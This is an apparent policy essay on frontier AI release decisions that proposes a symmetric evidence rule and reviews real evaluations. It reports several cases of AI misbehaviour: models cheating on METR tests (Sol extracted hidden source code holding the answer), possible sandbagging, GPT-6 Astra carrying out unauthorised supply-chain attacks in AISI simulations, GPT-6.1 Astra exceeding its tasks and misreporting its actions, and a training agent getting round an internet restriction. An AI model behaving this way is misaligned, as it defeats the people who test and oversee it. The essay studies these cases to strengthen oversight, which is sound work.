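In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report what they found when they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped develop, so they were not neutral about its value.

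They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and the tests but found the claim underspecified. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" precisely or said whether the "model" included the tools and memory around it. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. Without those details, nobody can tell whether the tests represent the system in use.

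The reviewers then looked for exceptions to the first step. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

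The CrowdStrike example is strong because one change got through ordinary controls and caused billions of dollars of damage. Knight Capital's loss supports the reviewers' point less well because it falls below their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, and they show that ordinary oversight can fail, but not how likely a scheming model would be to find and exploit such a failure.

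For the second step, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They chose not to assign numbers because too many would have been guesses.

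They also wrote three counter-cases:

- The evaluations could not establish inability. The tests of situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.
- Human oversight might not work as assumed. An AI model can act faster and produce more than people can review, many copies can make the same mistake, and tired or trusting reviewers may miss it.
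- Tests of the finished model were not enough. In aviation and other safety-critical industries, regulators also look at how a company develops and manages its product.

The objection about sandbagging is fair, though it applies mainly to favourable results, because a model that hides its abilities looks safer than it is. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is not sandbagging, so if reviewers required proof, no test of inability could count. DeepMind could more realistically show that determined efforts to draw out the abilities had failed, and that the same efforts had succeeded on a model known to be hiding such abilities.

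DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms. DeepMind may have intended the safety case as research. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card cited it, but the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on it to approve the deployment. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict for a research example. If it was only an example, the public still does not know which argument supported the decision.

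DeepMind expected the case to cover immediate successors within four months. During that time, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and other useful abilities that can also make a model better at scheming. The review took three months, so even if it had begun on the day of publication, about one month would have remained to use the findings.

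## A symmetric evidence rule for AI model releases

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could identify where its evidence was weak, but they had no way to tell whether DeepMind would have accepted equally weak evidence that Gemini was dangerous, because the company did not have to state in advance what evidence it would accept. A symmetric evidence rule for releases would require companies to do so.

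No regulator, institute or author seems to have proposed a complete rule of this kind. The nearest published proposal concerns conference papers and expressly leaves aside the governance of releases. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require a "claim inventory" from anyone who asserts that an advanced model is safe enough. Authors would list each claim, its scope, the material needed to check it, and any doubt arising because the tested checkpoint differs from the deployed one. If they could not show the material even to a confidential panel, they could still mention the claim as context, but not use it to justify a release.

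The rule below therefore takes its clauses from practice in other industries. It is not existing law.

| Clause | What it requires | Practice it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and plan first | Before testing, the developer writes down the safety claim, the version, the conditions of use, the number of runs and the results that would defeat the claim | Registration of drug trials |
| 2. Complete log | The developer records every run and every version tested, including abandoned runs | The duty to report all investigations of a new drug |
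| 3. One test of representativeness | Reviewers ask the same written questions about version, safeguards, tools and signs of a test, whatever the result | The FAA's comparison factors for aircraft structures |
| 4. Exclusion only for an identified cause | Nobody sets a result aside without showing what went wrong; reviewers make the same check on a random sample of passes | The FDA's guidance on out-of-specification results |
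| 5. Limited retests | The plan fixes how many retests the developer may run, and all of them count | The *Barr Laboratories* ruling |
| 6. Transfer in both directions | A developer who relies on an earlier version's passes must also carry forward its failures | Comparison of a derivative aircraft with the tested structure |
| 7. Independent decider | Someone outside the release team, with power to refuse, decides on the whole log and gives reasons | The separation of applicant and regulator |

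Clauses 2 to 4 cover the three kinds of symmetry a rule can require: in disclosure, representativeness and scrutiny. None of the clauses specifies how much weight a result should carry.

### Checking the results that nobody questions

A developer that wants to release a model wants it to fail tests of dangerous abilities. Evaluators who look for errors only in the model's successes are therefore checking only the results that count against release.

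The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating has not inflated its estimates. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined for cheating sometimes tried to cheat, and models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Both checks mainly correct results that make a model look too capable.

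The opposite error, mistaking a problem with the test for a lack of ability, is easier to miss. AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it triggered a security alert. If it had quietly given up, the result would have looked like an ordinary failure, which a reader could have taken for lack of ability. Limits on computing power can also hide ability, since AISI has found that an agent's measured ability changes when evaluators let it use more.

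Clause 4 would have reviewers draw a random sample of unchallenged results and look for broken tasks, refusals and deliberate underperformance as well as cheating. The sample need not be large. If 5% of the results are faulty, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and if 1% are faulty, a sample of 299 has the same chance.

Clause 5 allows a developer to run more tests on some things than on others. AISI's optstop tool, for example, keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. A stopping rule based on precision is far safer than one that stops at the first passing result, provided the developer adopts it before seeing results. Simple versions of such a rule still need a minimum number of runs, because a few identical results in a row can make an estimate look precise.

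METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of careful transfer under clause 6. METR had already concluded that small improvements on OpenAI's GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by letting a model spread and run outside human control. It applied that conclusion to the newer model after finding no important change in architecture, training incentives or what the model could act on. It also measured the newer model's abilities. Under clause 6, the same comparison would also carry over evidence of anything that had gone wrong with GPT-5. If a company calls two models similar so that it can reuse an earlier assessment under the EU Code's similar-model rule, it should not call them different when someone finds a flaw in the older one.

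### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

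METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
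|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did well on clauses 1 and 2. It had a standard method before it saw these results, published all three estimates, and called none of them robust. But a short time horizon helps a developer that wants to show its model is not too capable, so the standard method happened to suit OpenAI here.

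Each treatment requires an assumption that METR cannot check against the data. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that Sol could not have finished the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that Sol could have. Leaving the runs out assumes that the tasks on which Sol cheated were otherwise like the rest, but they were not, because excluding those runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

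Separating the claims reduces the difficulty. For the claim that Sol keeps to the rules, every cheating run counts in full as a failure. For a claim about ability, a cheating run is a missing result, and the developer should rely only on conclusions that hold under both extreme treatments. Suppose a company's policy allowed release if the horizon was below 40 hours. Only the first of the three estimates would fall below that limit, so the test would not support the release. The company could repair the tasks and repeat the test under a new plan, or find other evidence.

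METR used other evidence to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach the level of self-improvement OpenAI calls Critical. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement was reasonable for a model released into a well-studied series. But it depended heavily on results supplied by the developer, for which a plan and a complete log would have been most useful, and on a trend, which is a poor guide to whether a particular model has departed from it.

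METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported incidents, which suggested that it would also catch worse tendencies. METR accepted that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to escape detection. This is consistent, because if seeing misbehaviour raises confidence in the monitoring, not seeing it has to lower that confidence at least a little. If a developer took comfort from visible misbehaviour in one model and from its absence in the next, no model could fail its test.

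### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulated cybersecurity work without OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI counted how often the model carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra continued after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

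These results are good evidence that the Astra model, without its safeguards, sometimes exceeds clear limits. In these scenarios it did so more than four times as often as Sol. AISI acknowledged that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions.

These results do not give a rate for the released product, which OpenAI protects with trained refusals, automated classifiers and later checks for abuse. AISI has good reasons to test without some of these safeguards. OpenAI explained that in an earlier exercise with Sol, AISI turned off the cyber classifiers to measure underlying capability. But a release decision also needs the rate in the same scenarios with the safeguards on. If the safeguards stopped 95% of the attacks, for example, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5%.

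A different safeguard test cannot supply the missing evidence either. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, compared with 59% for Sol. That result is evidence about how the models respond when users ask for something harmful. In AISI's tests, the model went beyond what its user had asked for, so a filter on requests might not detect the problem.

OpenAI's own evidence, by contrast, favoured Astra. In its test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well respect limits better in most settings and worse in some, so OpenAI's results need not contradict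 the other evidence.

Clause 3 would stop anyone from discounting only one set of results. A reader who sets aside the 29.2% because the setting was artificial should also set aside OpenAI's 0% if that test was artificial. The reader should also ask how many runs a zero is based on. Zero occurrences in 50 independent runs would be consistent with a true rate of almost 6%.

It is reasonable to object that the attacks were only simulated, but the objection is weaker than it would have been a few months earlier. In the earlier exercise, covering seven models and 122 runs, AISI gave agents internet access, and some took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI attributed two of the 19 events to Sol and the rest to another company's models. The events show that agents sometimes behave this way outside a simulation, though they do not show what Astra would do.

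Socket, a security company, complained that OpenAI's launch announcement had left out the independent findings, although the system card described them. A complete log would not fix this unless the developer also reported both sets of results wherever it made the relevant claim.

### A null result from an older generation

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks that stood in for part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Hong and colleagues had registered the main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete the whole series.

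Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. A developer might be tempted to cite this trial years later as proof that language models do not help novices in the laboratory.

The trial was well planned, and its main result should count fully as evidence about the models of mid-2025. But so few people finished that the result leaves much uncertain even for those models. By a rough calculation, AI could have lowered the completion rate by about 9 percentage points or raised it by about 6, and a 6-point rise would nearly double the rate. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis made after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate should be reported alongside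 the registered result but should not replace it.

Clause 6 concerns what has changed since the old test and which way the change would push the result. Later models know more and give better practical guidance, so a 2025 finding that AI helped little is weak evidence about them. If the trial had found that AI doubled the completion rate, that would be much stronger evidence about later models, since a more capable model probably helps at least as much unless its safeguards prevent it. The same question applies to both findings, and the answers differ because abilities have grown. By the same reasoning, a null result from a stronger model would be useful evidence about a weaker one.

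A trial like this takes months, so developers will often have results only for older models. They can still use those results if they give the old and new models the same shorter tests. If the new model scores no higher and there is no sign that it is holding back, the old result becomes somewhat more relevant to the new model. If the new model scores much higher, the developer should either run a new trial or assume that the model helps.

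### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised tasks and had not always reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not name them. The model had also improved in that it was less inclined to give up on difficult work, but according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to trade that persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

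This is a clear case of an AI company basing a release decision on unfavourable test results. OpenAI could have objected that the tests were artificial, that the model had recognised them, or that safeguards would catch the problem. Instead, it gave up a launch, the day before its annual developer conference.

Outsiders still cannot tell whether OpenAI set the standard for release before it tested GPT-6.1, or how many versions it tried. They also cannot compare the decision with the one on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though it had also done worse than its predecessor on a test of staying within bounds, run by AISI. There may be a good reason for the difference. OpenAI's own tests had favoured GPT-6 Astra, and the problems in GPT-6.1 may have been broader or harder to contain. Under clause 7, whoever made the two decisions would have to write that reason down.

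Several reports of the decision also described an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident is evidence about OpenAI's monitoring and the model involved, but it counts against GPT-6.1 only if the two models are shown to be alike.

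Clause 6 would require the file for the later GPT-6.2 Astra to include GPT-6.1's two failures and an account of what OpenAI changed. Since GPT-6.2 shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 did, reviewers should ask whether any better score on the same evaluations comes from a correction or from the model recognising the test.

### Who should decide

Companies, evaluators and governments have proposed ways to involve outsiders more in release decisions, but most of these proposals give outsiders access without authority over the decisions.

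In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI was an early trial of this kind of arrangement.

METR makes a good case that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether a model is well behaved or has only become better at evading monitoring. An ordinary test before release does not provide that access. But METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's report. METR says that this review did not alter its conclusions, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. It also warns that OpenAI could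 legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public therefore should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, has firmer published terms. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not redact results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the outcome, and it says in its report whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. An embedded evaluator would need at least these protections. Someone who spends months inside a company may also start to share its staff's view of what counts as a minor problem, so a company should not choose the same person indefinitely.

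Governments have access to some models but little power over releases. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that AISI does not approve or ban models. It tests them under voluntary agreements, which can be fragile. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that a British minister said the following month that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If an outside test does not take place, for whatever reason, the developer should record it as missing and claim no credit for the lack of bad findings.

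A legal duty to produce a safety case would give the decider something definite to judge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reconsider how AI developers should use safety cases, drawing on the method's origins in safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and made a proposal on safety cases. But a company can build a safety case around its favourable results, as the Nimrod case showed, so the duty should come with clauses 1 to 6, which determine what evidence the safety case must include.

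The decision-maker must also understand the case. Developers can now use AI to write long, coherent documents that nobody in the company has fully thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers sign a statement of their own understanding. They would have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it, and make predictions from it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried its tests on real decision-makers.

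Until a regulator can refuse a release, someone in the company will probably make the decision. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) looks at one way to make that person somewhat more independent of the release team. The person could report to the board, have no bonus tied to the launch date, and send a copy of every decision to an outside body. This is weaker than the separation between Boeing and the FAA, which did not prevent the 787 battery fires.

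### Objections to the rule

Developers may test less if every result counts. Suppose a voluntary test has a 10% chance of delaying a release, and a company that passes gains nothing because nobody had asked for the test. A company in a hurry will skip it. A regulator could respond by requiring a minimum set of tests, covering at least biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception and staying within authorised limits, with enough runs to support the claim. If the company had not examined a hazard outside that set, the regulator could assume that its model is as dangerous in that respect as the most dangerous comparable model. Not testing would then count against the company, and extra testing could only improve its position or leave it unchanged.

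The set would need hidden cases to discourage tuning. SecureBio already holds back some tasks and compares models' performance on those with performance on the rest. It gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot target individual tasks.

Full reports can also give away dangerous information. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers: for the public, for trusted experts, and for the few parties that can act on it. The tier may depend on the result. For example, if a model has a serious weakness that someone could exploit, the public report should not name the model. Some experts consulted for the brief thought developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because they then have less to hide.

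Both positions are sensible for any single report, but together they would produce a public record that covers favourable results in more detail than unfavourable ones, much like the medical journals' record on antidepressants. Confidential filing would keep this from misleading the decision-maker. The developer would send the regulator the same documents, by the same deadline, whatever the outcome. It would also publish a short notice stating how many tests it ran, how many results it has withheld and whether the withheld results would change a reader's conclusion. Trade secrets could be filed confidentially too. Holding many such files would make the regulator a target for theft, so it should collect the evidence behind a decision and not, for instance, copies of the models.

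The objection about exploratory red-teaming is harder to answer. Skilled testers find new dangers by trying odd ideas, most of which reveal nothing. If they had to register every attempt and defend every result, they would try fewer. The rule can allow for this by requiring a declared line between exploratory and deciding tests. Before the line, testers can change their methods freely and need only keep automatic logs. At the line, the developer freezes the version and files its plan.

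No exploratory result would count towards approval, however good. A serious exploratory failure would not by itself prevent approval, but the developer would have to add a deciding test for it. If testers can reproduce the failure in the frozen version, it also refutes any claim that the model cannot behave that way. Nobody could switch a test between exploratory and deciding after seeing its result, because a developer could then call every failure exploratory.

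Delaying a release also does harm, including to people who would have used the model for medicine, research or defence against cyberattacks. A test is worth the delay if it is expected to prevent more harm than the delay causes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 1,000 times as much harm as a month's delay, a month of testing is worthwhile when it has more than one chance in 1,000 of stopping such a release. The chance will usually be higher than that for a model with new abilities. It may be lower for a minor update to a well-tested model, and a short comparison with the previous version should then be enough.

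A developer can save more time by filing its plan early and testing checkpoints during training than by hurrying the evaluators. That way, it finds most failures before the version it wants to release is ready. AISI warns that faster releases may leave outside evaluators unable to do the checks that reliable results require. METR could not obtain a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol even with access to the final checkpoint.
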